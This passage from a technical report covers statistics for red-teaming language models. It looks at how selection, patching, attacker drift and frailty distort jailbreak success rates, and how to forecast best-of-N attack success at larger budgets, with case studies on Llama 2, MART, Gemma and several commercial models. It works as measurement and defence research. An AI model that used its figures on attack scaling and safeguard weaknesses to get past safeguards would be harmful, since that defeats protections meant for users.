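Repeated attacks on the whole pool can still mislead if the developer trains the model on prompts that the red team broke. Suppose that after ten attempts the developer teaches the model to refuse the exact wording of the 27 broken prompts and changes nothing else. The success rate on the original 100 falls from 6.8% to 0.9%, but on new prompts from the same source it is still 6.8%. The model is safer on those 27 prompts, but an attacker has no reason to use only those.

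To distinguish selection from real improvement, the team can set aside a random part of the prompt pool before the first round. Nobody trains on these prompts or removes any of them, and developers do not see them. In each round, the team attacks the whole set with a fixed number of attempts. Random choice matters because leftover prompts, or ones that somebody found interesting, would differ from the rest of the pool from the start.

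The test needs enough prompts or enough attempts on each prompt. With one attempt per prompt and different prompts each round, it takes about 650 prompts per round to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 6.8% and 3.4% at the usual 5% significance level. Making ten attempts on each of the same 100 prompts every round works better for these two rates, because comparing each prompt with itself cancels out differences between prompts.

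A reference set also becomes less useful with reuse. Attackers who see the same 100 prompts every month will learn them, and the developer may indirectly tune the model to them by choosing whichever patch scores best on the set. A team can delay this by splitting the reserve into batches and opening a new one every few rounds, though changing batches adds some noise.

### Cross the models with fresh and surviving items

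Many teams discover the problem only after a campaign, when they have a list of surviving prompts and a new version of the model. They can still separate selection from real improvement if they still have the old model and can draw more prompts from the original source. They attack both models with fresh prompts and with the surviving prompts under the same conditions, which gives four success rates.

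| | Fresh prompts | Survivors of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6.8% | 1.2% |
| New model | 3.4% | 0.6% |

Comparing the columns shows that the new model breaks half as often as the old one, on both fresh prompts and survivors. Comparing the rows shows that fresh prompts break either model about 5.7 times as often as survivors do. A report that compared the first week of the campaign (6.8%) with the latest test (0.6%) would multiply these two differences together and claim an elevenfold gain, although only the twofold part is real improvement.

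The improvement looks very different when measured in percentage points, at 3.4 for fresh prompts and 0.6 for survivors. An absolute difference depends on the starting rate. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues warn that categories with many unsafe responses before an attack have less room to get worse during it. Ratios are easier to compare between the columns here, though they become unstable when a cell has only two or three successes.

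The two columns can show different results. If the patch helps only with weak prompts and lowers their p from 0.3 to 0.13, the rate on fresh prompts halves, but the rate on survivors falls only from 1.2% to 1.1%. A team that tested the new model on its old list of unbroken prompts would conclude that the patch had failed. The rate on survivors can also fall more than the rate on fresh prompts, if a developer studies the survivors closely and fixes something that few ordinary requests depend on. For users, the rate on fresh prompts is usually the one that matters.

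The survivors also need the most attempts. Telling 1.2% from 0.6% takes about 3,900 attempts on each model, or 53 for each of the 73 survivors. The team must keep testing survivors even after they break, or selection will start again. It should also exclude the original ten failures from the results, since every prompt on the list has them by definition.

All four cells should use the same attackers, judge and sampling settings, ideally in the same week and in random order. Even then, the test measures the change in success rate but does not identify its cause. In version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, three of the five large systems gave fewer unsafe responses with an attack than without one. Maple and colleagues list three possible reasons: the system detected the attack, the system could not understand the disguised request, or the judge could not understand the disguised answer. Only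 the first is a working defence, and a more capable model might lose the protection that comes from not understanding the request.

### Use frailty regression when only stopped data exist

Sometimes the team has only the attempts up to each first success. If it ran the full original pool on both models and stopped at the first success each time, a simple comparison still works. Suppose a prompt's hazard on the new model is r times its hazard on the old one. When p is small, the chance that the new model breaks in fewer attempts, given that one of the two does, is

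$$\frac{r}{1+r}.$$

Each prompt's own vulnerability cancels out, so the formula is the same for weak and tough prompts. If the old model broke first on 40 prompts and the new model on 20, the estimate of r is 20/40, or 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.86. Ties and prompts on which neither model broke add no information.

This is the simplest case of the stratified Cox model that Talokar and colleagues used to compare languages. Their baseline was English with no extra reasoning budget and no defence, so the same regression can estimate the effect of a defence within each harmful behaviour. In a comparison between model versions, x would mark the new model and each prompt would be its own stratum.

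A single campaign with a patch halfway through is much harder to analyze, because no prompt is tested from its first attempt on both versions. The team has to estimate the distribution of frailty from the attempts before the patch, predict how the hazard would have continued without it, and compare that prediction with the observed hazard. Suppose a patch halves every p after the fifth attempt in the example pool. A Beta distribution fitted to the hazards at the first and fifth attempts predicts 2.4% at the sixth, close to the 2.2% that selection alone would give. The hazard after the patch is 1.1%, so the team would correctly infer that the patch roughly halved the hazard.

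With 100 prompts, however, those percentages mean about 1.9 expected successes against 0.9, a difference too small to detect. Waiting for more attempts can cause a different error if the team chooses the wrong frailty distribution. By attempt 21, the Beta distribution predicts a hazard of 0.8% without a patch, when the true figure would be 1.0%. A team with a very large pool could therefore conclude that an unchanged model had become easier to break.

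A more flexible frailty distribution helps. In simulations that Heckman and Taber report, a method that fits a small number of frailty groups to the data estimated the time trend and the effects of explanatory variables rather well, although it estimated the frailty distribution badly. This is encouraging for a team that only wants to know whether the model changed. But they also cite a result by Ishwaran that, for some frailty distributions, precision can improve as slowly as the logarithm of the sample size. At that rate, doubling the precision of a study of 100 prompts would require 10,000 prompts.

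Leaving frailty out of the regression altogether is worse. Ridder and Verbakel, in *On the estimation of the proportional hazards model in the presence of unobserved heterogeneity*, found that this makes the effects of explanatory variables look too small and makes the hazard appear to fall faster, or rise more slowly, over time than it does. A red team that made this mistake would underestimate a safeguard's effect on a given prompt and infer a general improvement over time that never happened.

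A significant frailty term does not prove selection either. Balan and Putter reanalysed infections in 38 kidney patients, each with at most two recorded intervals. Without explanatory variables, the frailty estimate was not significant. Adding the patient's sex should have reduced the estimate by explaining some of the differences between patients, but it made the estimate significant instead. The evidence for frailty disappeared again when they included disease type, and an earlier analysis had found that removing one unusual patient also eliminated it. They could not tell from these results whether patients differed in frailty or the effect of sex changed over time. A red team with one or two stopped runs per prompt is in the same position, and should treat the regression as a reason to collect better data.

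### Check whether the attackers have changed

A success rate can also fall because the attackers got worse. Repeated trials and reference sets do not rule this out, since a weaker attacker would succeed less often on every pass. The crossed test avoids the problem only if the same attackers work on both models at about the same time.

An automated attacker's attacks can become less varied without becoming less effective. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for success, while a second model learned to refuse the attacks that worked. At each check, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours. Tava measured the average distance between attacks on the same behaviour using a sentence encoder, a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. Attack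 Diversity Retention (ADR) is this distance divided by the distance for the untrained attacker, so 1 means no change in spread and 0.75 means the spread fell by a quarter.

After 12 rounds, ADR was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs. Over the same period, the share of behaviours on which the first attack succeeded rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. Tava measured this share against a frozen copy of the defending model, so the rise comes only from the attacker's improvement.

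The mix of strategies also shifted. Automated labelling sorted the successful attacks into seven families. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% of successes in the first three training updates to 63% in the last three, while requests for the content in another format fell from 53% to 16%. In one run, a single family accounted for 79% of successes by the end. If a patch blocked that family and the attacker did not adapt, the attacker's success rate could fall by nearly four fifths, although the model would be no better protected against the other six.

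Some of the measured narrowing may come from the attacks getting longer. They grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer texts tend to lie closer together in the encoder. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was smaller, with ADR at 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 and confidence intervals that reached above 0.75 in all three runs. Nobody checked the strategy labels by hand. Tava also decided when to stop training after seeing earlier results, which makes the intervals look more precise than they are. The attacks narrowed in every run, but two of the three attackers became more varied first, so a single early check could have missed the narrowing.

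Red-teamers can become less effective for more ordinary reasons. A team that has spent six weeks on the same difficult prompts may be tired or bored, its best members may have moved to another project, or the prize money may be gone. A table of attempts and successes does not record these changes.

Running the current attackers on the old model with fresh prompts shows how much of the decline comes from the attackers and how much from the model. Suppose the original attackers succeeded 6.8% of the time on the old model and the current ones succeed 1.7% of the time on the new one, both with fresh prompts. The whole fourfold drop comes from the model if the current attackers still reach 6.8% on the old model, and from the attackers if they reach only 1.7%. A result of 3.4% means the attackers are half as effective as they were and the new model is half as easy for them to break. Human attackers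 should not know which model they are facing, because they may try harder against the one they expect to break.

Attackers adapt to their target. A team or program that has practised on the new model for months may have dropped techniques that worked only on the old one, which would make it look weaker against the old model than it really is. Running the original attackers on the new model gives a second estimate of the model's improvement, and a large difference between the two estimates suggests that the attackers have specialised in this way. For an automated attacker, this requires saving a copy of the whole system at the start. Saving only its successful attacks is not enough, because many of them would fail if sent again.

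## Reading a decline when the model is patched between rounds

Many red teams report their successes to a developer, who tries to repair the model before the next round. A falling success rate may then reflect a real gain, because a repair that works removes a flaw from the model, whereas dropping a broken prompt changes only the test. But a team that records only its new findings would see the same curve in both cases.

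Suppose a model has 10 large flaws and 100 small ones. A random attack has a 1% chance of exploiting each large flaw and a 0.05% chance of exploiting each small one, and never exploits two at once, so 15% of attacks succeed. The developer repairs each flaw as soon as the team finds it.

| Attempts so far | Repairs so far | Large flaws left | Small flaws left | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
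| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 15.0% |
| 100 | 11 | 3.7 | 95.1 | 8.4% |
| 500 | 32 | 0.1 | 77.9 | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 3.0% |

The first 11 repairs lower the success rate by 6.6 percentage points, and the last 17 lower it by less than one. By the end, the model is five times as hard to break.

Suppose the developer repairs nothing and the team stops counting flaws it has already found. Its rate of new findings still falls from 15% to 3%, but an attacker succeeds 15% of the time throughout. To learn whether repairs worked, the team has to retest the old flaws or try the same fresh attacks on both the old and new models.

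### Software faults of equal and unequal size

Software engineers have modelled this process since the early 1970s, when they began to predict a program's reliability from the times between its failures. Jelinski and Moranda's model of 1972 is one of the earliest. As *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) sets out, it assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each fault causes failures at the same constant rate φ, and that programmers repair each fault instantly and perfectly when it first causes a failure. After i repairs, the program's failure rate is

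$$\lambda_i = \varphi\,(N-i).$$

Every repair lowers the rate by the same amount, and after N repairs the program is perfect.

Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, rejected the assumption that all faults contribute equally. If their rates differ, the most active faults tend to cause failures first, so early repairs bring more than later ones. When the relative rates follow a gamma distribution with variance γ, the failure rate after i repairs and a testing time t is

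$$\lambda(t) = (N-i)\,\frac{\varphi}{1+\gamma\varphi t},$$

where φ is now the average rate per fault at the start. The fraction is the demographers' gamma frailty formula, applied to the faults still in the program. Each repair lowers the failure rate by the current value of this fraction, which shrinks as testing goes on. If γ is zero, all faults are alike and the formula reduces to Jelinski and Moranda's, as *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* (2026) notes.

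In *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, Littlewood and Sofer tested the equal-fault model on failure data from real programs and found its predictions too optimistic on almost every data set. For one program, the fitted model implied after the 25th failure that no faults remained, and it implied the same after each further failure up to the 38th. A better estimation method improved the predictions on every data set, but they usually remained too optimistic.

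Littlewood and Sofer attributed the remaining error to the assumption that every fault contributes equally to the failure rate. The rate drops steeply while programmers are removing the faults that contribute most, and a model that assumes every fix lowers the rate by the same amount extends that steep decline towards zero. A red team that expected its tenth patch to help as much as its first would make the same mistake.

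Further improvement also takes more and more testing. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes tests of a command and control system in which the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and 130th failures. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units over the same interval, so an improvement of less than fourfold took almost twelve times as much testing.

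Some faults are so rare that testing will hardly ever find them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from Adams's 1984 study of large IBM software systems, in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from removing, early on, a few defects that caused errors often. A fault that causes one error in 5,000 years on one computer still causes about 200 a year across a million computers.

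The theory fits language models less well than software for two reasons. First, ordinary users run into software faults by chance, whereas attackers search for flaws and share what they find, so a flaw that is rare in testing can become common in use. Second, a software fault is usually a definite mistake in the code that a programmer can remove, whereas further training may make a whole family of attacks less likely to work without stopping any of them, or may stop one wording while similar ones still work.

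Even in software, a new release is sometimes less reliable than the one before, according to the textbook page *Reliability growth models*. Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad fix can increase unreliability without limit, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by that fix.

### False repairs

Suppose a prompt with a 5% chance of success on each attempt succeeds once, the developer ships a patch, and the team retries the prompt. Even if the patch did nothing, the retry will fail 95% of the time.

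An unpatched prompt fails n retests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For this to be below 5%, so that an unbroken run of failures is reasonable evidence of a repair, the team needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} \quad\text{for small } p.$$

| p before the patch | Chance that one retest fails with no patch | Failed retests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 5 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 9 |
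| 0.15 | 85% | 19 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 299 |

The row for 0.15 is realistic because, in Hughes and colleagues' experiments, successful texts worked again on Gemini 1.5 Pro 15% of the time. A developer who retested each of those texts once could have reported an 85% repair rate without changing the model.

Usually the team doesn't know p, only that the prompt succeeded, which makes a high p more likely. If the pool follows the Beta distribution used earlier, with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, prompts that succeed on the first attempt have an average p of 25%. With no patch, a prompt chosen at random from these would have an 18% chance of failing ten retests in a row. The chance of failing every retest drops below 5% only at 31 retests.

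Retesting on the old model as well lets the team estimate how much of the decline came from the patch. In the pool of 20 weak and 80 tough prompts, about 27 break within ten attempts. Ten new attempts on each of these 27 should produce about 59 successes on the old model, and about 29 on the new one if the patch halved every p. That difference is easy to detect, even though ten retests are too few to estimate any single prompt's p well.

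Retests also give an upper bound on the remaining vulnerability. After 59 failed attacks in a row, the team can be fairly confident that p is below 5%, but it needs about 600 to be as confident that p is below 0.5%. These bounds apply only to the wording the team retested.

A patch can also stop an attack by breaking the system. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had one AI agent attack a web application with ten known vulnerabilities while another repaired the code. A defence counted as successful only if the attack failed and the application still worked. In a comparison system without an attacking agent, the repairs put the application out of service in up to 60% of cases. The repairing agent in *RvB*, working from the attacker's detailed reports, closed 90% of the vulnerabilities by the fifth round and caused no disruption. For a language model, the equivalent check is whether it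 still answers harmless requests.

### Llama 2 and MART

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes one of the first large campaigns of this kind. More than 350 people took part in a series of exercises, and Meta used their dialogues to train safer versions of the model. For the version with 7 billion parameters, the number of violating prompts created per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds.

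The red-teamers' ideas can run out much as a fixed list of prompts would, although they were not working from one. If people try their best tricks first and avoid those they have already reported, they find fewer new violations per hour even against an unchanged model. A change in the team or in the harms it was looking for could have the same effect. Having later red-teamers attack an early version would have separated these explanations, but the account of the campaign does not mention such a test.

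Meta also tracked the share of prompts from earlier exercises that had succeeded then but failed on each new candidate model, which averaged 90%. If the model had not been repaired, the successful prompts would need an average p of only 10% to produce that result. Some red-teamers described their attacks on early models as reliable, which suggests a higher p, so much of the 90% probably reflects real improvement. But Meta had trained on data from those exercises, so the improvement may not extend to new prompts.

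*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) automated the cycle of attacking and patching. One language model wrote attacks similar to those that had succeeded in the previous round, and the target model trained on its own safest and most helpful replies to them. After each of four rounds, Ge and colleagues measured how often the target replied unsafely to three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
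|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval (752 held-out prompts) | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic Harmless (2,312 prompts from another source) | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Newly written attacks | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

Selection cannot explain the first two rows, because every version of the model was tested on all the prompts and trained on none of them. The judge is a bigger concern, because the reward model that scored these replies had also chosen the training data, so the target may partly have learned to produce replies that it scores well. On SafeEval, the reward model recorded an 85% drop in unsafe replies, while human raters recorded a drop of a little over half, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The human ratings still show a substantial improvement on prompts the model had never seen.

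The third row is harder to interpret. Each new attack was modelled on one that had worked rather than one that had failed, and this selection would tend to raise the success rate. The later fall must come from a stronger target, a weaker attacker or both. Tava's attackers, which also trained on their own successes, lost variety over time. Ge and colleagues don't report how often the later attacks succeeded against the original model, which would have shown whether the attacker had weakened.

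### Old attacks on new systems

A developer can store successful attacks and replay them on every later version. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues did this with a guardrail, a set of rules that screens requests before they reach a model. In each of four rounds, an automated attacker tried to get harmful requests past the guardrail. Another model then wrote new rules based on the successful attacks.

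The share of requests that the attacker failed to break rose from 0% to 45%. The attacker tried every request again in each round, with up to 30 attempts, so the easy requests stayed in the count. It started each round with no memory of the previous one, so fatigue or a change in its habits is unlikely to explain the rise.

The average number of attempts per successful attack rose from 1.5 to 11.1. The average understates the change because it excludes the 45% of requests on which the attacker never succeeded. If the attacker used all 30 attempts on each of those, about 3% of its attempts succeeded in the last round, compared with about two thirds at the start.

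Huang and colleagues also tested each guardrail on the successful attacks from its own and earlier rounds. Some of these attacks had succeeded only by luck, so the defence rate would rise somewhat at the first retest after a repair even if the new rules did nothing. Luck would not explain any rise after that, yet the defence rate on each stored set kept rising with later guardrails. This further rise is evidence of real hardening, though some of the rules came from those same attacks.

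The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar prompts. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, the final guardrail raised the defence rate from 96% to 99%, a difference that chance could easily produce in a sample of 100 prompts.

Old attacks can have a low success rate even when nobody has repaired the flaws behind them. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models. Mitra used an automated search to develop attacks against each generation, then replayed them on the other three.

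| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks developed against this model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Attacks developed against other generations | 4.7–7.9% | – | 4.5–6.7% | 1.4–2.8% |
| 400 unmodified harmful requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 but only 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. Attacks from later generations also did badly on Gemma 1, which nobody could have patched against attacks that did not yet exist. So most of the drop comes from attacks being specific to the model they were developed on, rather than from fixes to Gemma 3's weaknesses. The slightly lower rates on Gemma 4 may reflect some general hardening, though Mitra considers the differences small compared with the variation between runs.

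The unmodified requests are a better test of change between generations because every model received the same 400. The success rate doubled from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and then fell back. If the requests were independent, each change would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Gemma 4 did about as well as Gemma 1 on this test, so its advantage lies mainly in resisting attacks developed specifically against it. Mitra treats that advantage as directional because each model had only three runs.

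The judge is again a weakness, because a larger model agreed with only 34 of the 46 harmful verdicts that Mitra checked. The first version of the paper counted every non-refusal as a success, which made replayed attacks look 6 to 16 times as effective as they do under the stricter rule.

### New attacks on matched tasks

Writing new attacks for each system avoids the problem of stale attacks, as long as the tasks are comparable. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe such a test at OpenAI in *IH-Challenge*. They trained GPT-5-Mini to obey higher-priority instructions, such as a developer's, when a user's message conflicts with them. They hired 127 people to attack the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with a monitor that checked its replies.

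| | GPT-5-Mini | After training | After training, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attacked | 271 | 265 | 268 |
| Average attempts per task | 32.8 | 52.4 | 43.1 |
| Tasks broken | 36.2% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Reported success per attempt | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The last row gives the most dramatic result but is the least reliable. Success per attempt falls automatically when people spend more attempts on hard tasks. In the pool of 20 weak and 80 tough prompts, a team that stops at each first success and makes at most 10 attempts per prompt succeeds on 3.3% of its attempts. Raising the limit to 50 halves the rate to 1.6%, although the model is the same and the share of prompts broken rises from 27% to 52%.

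The reported rates are also higher than the 1.1%, 0.2% and 0.2% we get by dividing the share of tasks broken by the average number of attempts. The reported rates are probably averages of each task's success rate, and such an average gives most weight to tasks that broke quickly.

The share of tasks broken is much stronger evidence. Extra attempts can only raise it on an unchanged model, yet it fell by two thirds while the average number of attempts rose by 60%. The tasks were also not just those left unbroken in an earlier round. Each combination of task type and system had its own bounty, usually $510, split among the people who broke it. Hard combinations paid more per person because fewer people shared the bounty, which gave red-teamers a reason to persist.

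The monitor's contribution is less certain. The number of broken tasks fell from about 31 to 19 with the monitor in place, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. People also made fewer attempts per task against the monitored system, which by itself would lower the share of tasks they broke.

After training, the model's score on versions of the tasks without conflicting instructions rose from 79% to 100%, so its resistance did not come simply from refusing more. Its replies did become slightly less popular in general conversation. Guo and colleagues then kept the hardened model fixed and trained an automated attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed, so the model's resistance to human red-teamers did not carry over fully to an attacker trained against it at length.

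Gains can also disappear in the next release. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), discussed earlier, compares three of Anthropic's Claude models on the same 7,826 harmful requests. Each model faced two automated methods, one that searches step by step for a version of the request that works and one that makes a single persuasive rewording.

| Attack success rate per request and method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
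|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Step-by-step search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Cybersecurity requests, both methods | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Child-safety requests, both methods | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |

No request left the pool between models, so selection cannot explain the differences. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is the cleaner one because the same model wrote the attacks on both. From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, the attack success rate halved overall and fell to a seventh for persuasion. Both rates were higher on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, than on Opus 4.8.

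Part of that reversal may come from the attacker. For Fable 5.1, the researchers switched to a newer attacking model and did not test Fable 5 again with it. They argue that a stronger attacker should have raised success about equally for both methods, whereas persuasion became 18 times as effective and search less than twice as effective. This argument is weakened by a difference between the methods: persuasion relies on a single rewording with no feedback from the target, so it may depend more on the attacker's writing skill. The researchers also conclude, more cautiously, that the direction of the change is more reliable than its size, which seems right.

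The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the five judging models must label a reply harmful for it to count. Fable 5.1 does worse than Opus 4.8 if the threshold is three or more, and slightly better if it is one or two. Fable 5 ranks safest at every threshold.

Fable 5 also replied to fewer attacks, 56% compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attacks that drew a reply, step-by-step search succeeded about equally often on the two models (9.7% and 10.1%), and the researchers conclude that Fable 5 did better under search largely because it refused more. But selection affects this comparison, because the two models answered different requests. If Fable 5 declined the requests on which it was most vulnerable, the ones it answered were easier to defend against than those Opus 4.8 answered. They could also have been harder, and we can't tell which from the rates alone. An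 attack that gets no reply has failed, so the success rate over all attacks is the better guide to risk, provided the model still answers harmless requests.

The cybersecurity results are the best evidence of hardening that lasted. Success on the same requests fell from 9.24% on Opus 4.8 to 0.28% on Fable 5, and rose only to 1.17% on Fable 5.1. If the newer attacking model was stronger, it would have raised the Fable 5.1 figure, so the change of attacker strengthens the case for hardening here.

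## Forecasting attack success beyond the tested budget

A red team may only have time for 100 attempts on each prompt, while a real attacker can automate 10,000. To estimate that attacker's success rate, the team has to extrapolate its measured curve beyond 100 attempts, and selection makes it easy to extrapolate the wrong curve.

### Choosing what to forecast

Suppose a team tries every prompt in a large pool 100 times against an unchanged model. The prompts' values of p follow the Beta distribution used earlier, with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, and 80% of the prompts succeed at least once. These data support several different forecasts.

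| What the team wants to know | Answer |
|---|---|
| Success rate of the next attempt on survivors | 0.48% |
| Share of survivors that break in 100 more attempts | 29% |
| Share of the original pool broken within 1,000 attempts | 93% |
| Success rate of a first attempt on fresh prompts | 10% |
| Share of fresh prompts broken within 100 attempts | 80% |
| Any of these for a new attack or a better attacker | Unknown |

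If the team applied its latest hazard to fresh prompts, it would expect 1 − (1 − 0.0048)^100, or 38%, to break within 100 attempts. The true figure is 80%. If the team instead assumed that the 10% success rate of first attempts lasts, it would overestimate the figure at almost 100%.

The latest hazard is also wrong for the original pool, because it is too high. If the hazard stayed at 0.48%, 99.7% of the pool would have broken by attempt 1,000. Because it keeps falling, the correct share is 93%.

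### Fitting the spread of vulnerability

Feng, Liu and colleagues developed a forecasting method called SABER, which they set out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. A team using it makes n attempts on every prompt and counts the successes, k, for each. If the p values follow a Beta distribution, the chance of k successes on a prompt is

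$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,\frac{B(k+\alpha,\; n-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where B is the beta function, which any statistics package can compute. A program then finds the α and β that make the full set of counts most likely. In this calculation, a prompt with no successes is evidence of a low p, but the fit never sets its p to zero. The calculation also works if n differs between prompts, so a team can include prompts that it dropped after their first success.

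For large N, the share of prompts still unbroken is close to a constant multiplied by N^(−α). The constant cancels when we compare two budgets, which leaves

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \;\approx\; (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The team has measured ASR@n directly, so it needs the fit only to estimate α. In the example, 20.2% of prompts are unbroken after 100 attempts. Multiplying by (100/1,000)^0.5 gives 6.4% unbroken after 1,000, or an ASR@1000 of 93.6%, compared with the exact value of 93.5%.

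Attack success grows more slowly with the budget when α is small, because more of the unbroken prompts stay unbroken after each increase. A tenfold increase leaves 32% of them unbroken with α = 0.5 and 69% with α = 0.16. (The paper states in one place that risk grows rapidly when α is small, which contradicts the formula and the results.) Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack with a fitted α of 0.16 did better on the first attempt than one with an α of 0.37. The attack with the larger α was ahead by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had broken 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other attack.

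Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts on each request in all 12 combinations, which gave them an accurate ASR@1000. They forecast the same figure from only 100 of those attempts per request, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points.

They compared this with a simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate, k/n, into 1 − (1 − k/n)^N. Its mean error was 12.04 points. A request with no successes in 100 attempts has an observed rate of zero, so this method treats it as unbreakable at any budget. In the Beta example it would predict about 80% for both ASR@1000 and ASR@10,000.

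SABER's average error looks small partly because, in half of the combinations, the attack broke over 97% of requests within 1,000 attempts, which left little room for a large error. The worst forecast was 82.5% when the actual rate was 88.6%, so it predicted about 50% more unbroken requests than there were. Of the 12 forecasts, one was exact, two were too high and nine were too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety estimate because it understates the risk.

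Solving the formula for the number of attempts gives how many are needed to break a given share of the pool. Using 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that one attack would need 466 attempts to reach 95%, and it needed 484. Two other predictions were 382 attempts, when the true number was 320, and 197, when it was 223. These targets were close to the tested budget, and predictions much further out depend heavily on α. In the Beta example, the formula gives about 1,600 attempts to reach 95%, but if the team estimated α at 0.4 instead of 0.5, it would get 3,300.

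Feng and colleagues simulated different ways to divide 10,000 attempts between prompts, and the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. This split is useful if the p values follow a Beta distribution, but ten attempts give very little information about prompts with p below 1%, so a team using it would rely almost entirely on the assumed shape. Many teams have too few prompts to divide their attempts this way. When Feng and colleagues cut the number of requests from 159 to 40, the mean error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

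SABER's simplest confidence interval accounts only for uncertainty in α. If α lies between 0.4 and 0.6 in the example, ASR@1000 lies between 92% and 95%. This interval is calculated as if the measured ASR@100 were exact, which is reasonable only if the forecast is for the same prompts. For new prompts, an ASR@100 of 80% measured on 100 prompts has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which affects the forecast more than the uncertainty in α does.

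### The shape of the hard tail

Success at large budgets depends on the prompts that are hardest to break, which a short test measures least well. If 100 attempts on a prompt all fail, the probability of success per attempt, p, could still be one in a thousand or one in a million. The fitted curve therefore relies on an assumption about p for these prompts, and reasonable assumptions can differ a lot.

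In Hughes and colleagues' tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the attack had broken 7.7% of requests after 50 attempts and 11.1% after 100. If we extend the trend between those two points to 7,200 attempts, we predict 29% assuming that 1 − ASR@N follows a power law, or 43% assuming, as Hughes and colleagues did, that −log(ASR@N) follows one. The actual figure was 48%. The two formulas are nearly the same once the attack has broken most requests, but almost 90% of requests were still unbroken after 100 attempts.

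Biroli, who disputes the fixed power law, ran long tests on Qwen2.5-7B. Doubling the budget would break about 20% of the remaining prompts at the rate measured around 30 attempts, but about 46% at the rate measured around 3,000. The chance that an attempt would break a remaining prompt still fell, but more slowly than a power law fitted to the early attempts would predict.

The log-normal distribution that Biroli proposes produces this pattern, because prompts become scarce faster and faster towards the hard end. A forecast based on a Beta distribution will tend to overestimate how many prompts stay unbroken. This could explain why most of SABER's errors were underestimates of the ASR.

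Biroli compared the two distributions by fitting them to data from up to 100 altered versions of each prompt, then testing them on a separate run of 10,000. The table gives the typical factor by which each forecast missed the share of prompts still unbroken beyond 100 attempts. A factor of 1 would be perfect, and a factor of 2 means the forecast was typically double or half the true share.

| Model and judge | Log-normal | Beta | Fixed power law |
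|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Granite Guardian | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench classifier | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Granite Guardian | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench classifier | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The log-normal forecast was the most accurate in every row. It was also the most accurate when Biroli fitted it to half the prompts and predicted the other half, and on a second set of prompts.

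However, these forecasts used more data than "100 attempts" suggests. The log-normal fit used 300 replies to each of 100 altered versions, or 30,000 replies per prompt, three times as many as the run it was predicting. The result shows that the log-normal shape describes these prompts well, but a team with only 100 replies per prompt, as SABER had, should not expect the same accuracy. Both of Biroli's long tests also used small models from one family and an attack that only adds random noise.

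How a fit treats unbroken prompts matters whichever distribution a team prefers. Biroli's fit keeps them as censored observations, but an earlier version dropped every prompt with fewer than three successes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier version excluded 20 of the 100 prompts and raised the typical p from 6.4% to 12.9%. On Qwen2.5-3B, with a success counted only if both judges agreed, dropping these prompts raised the typical forecasting error from a factor of 1.05 to almost 1.5.

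### A lowest level of vulnerability

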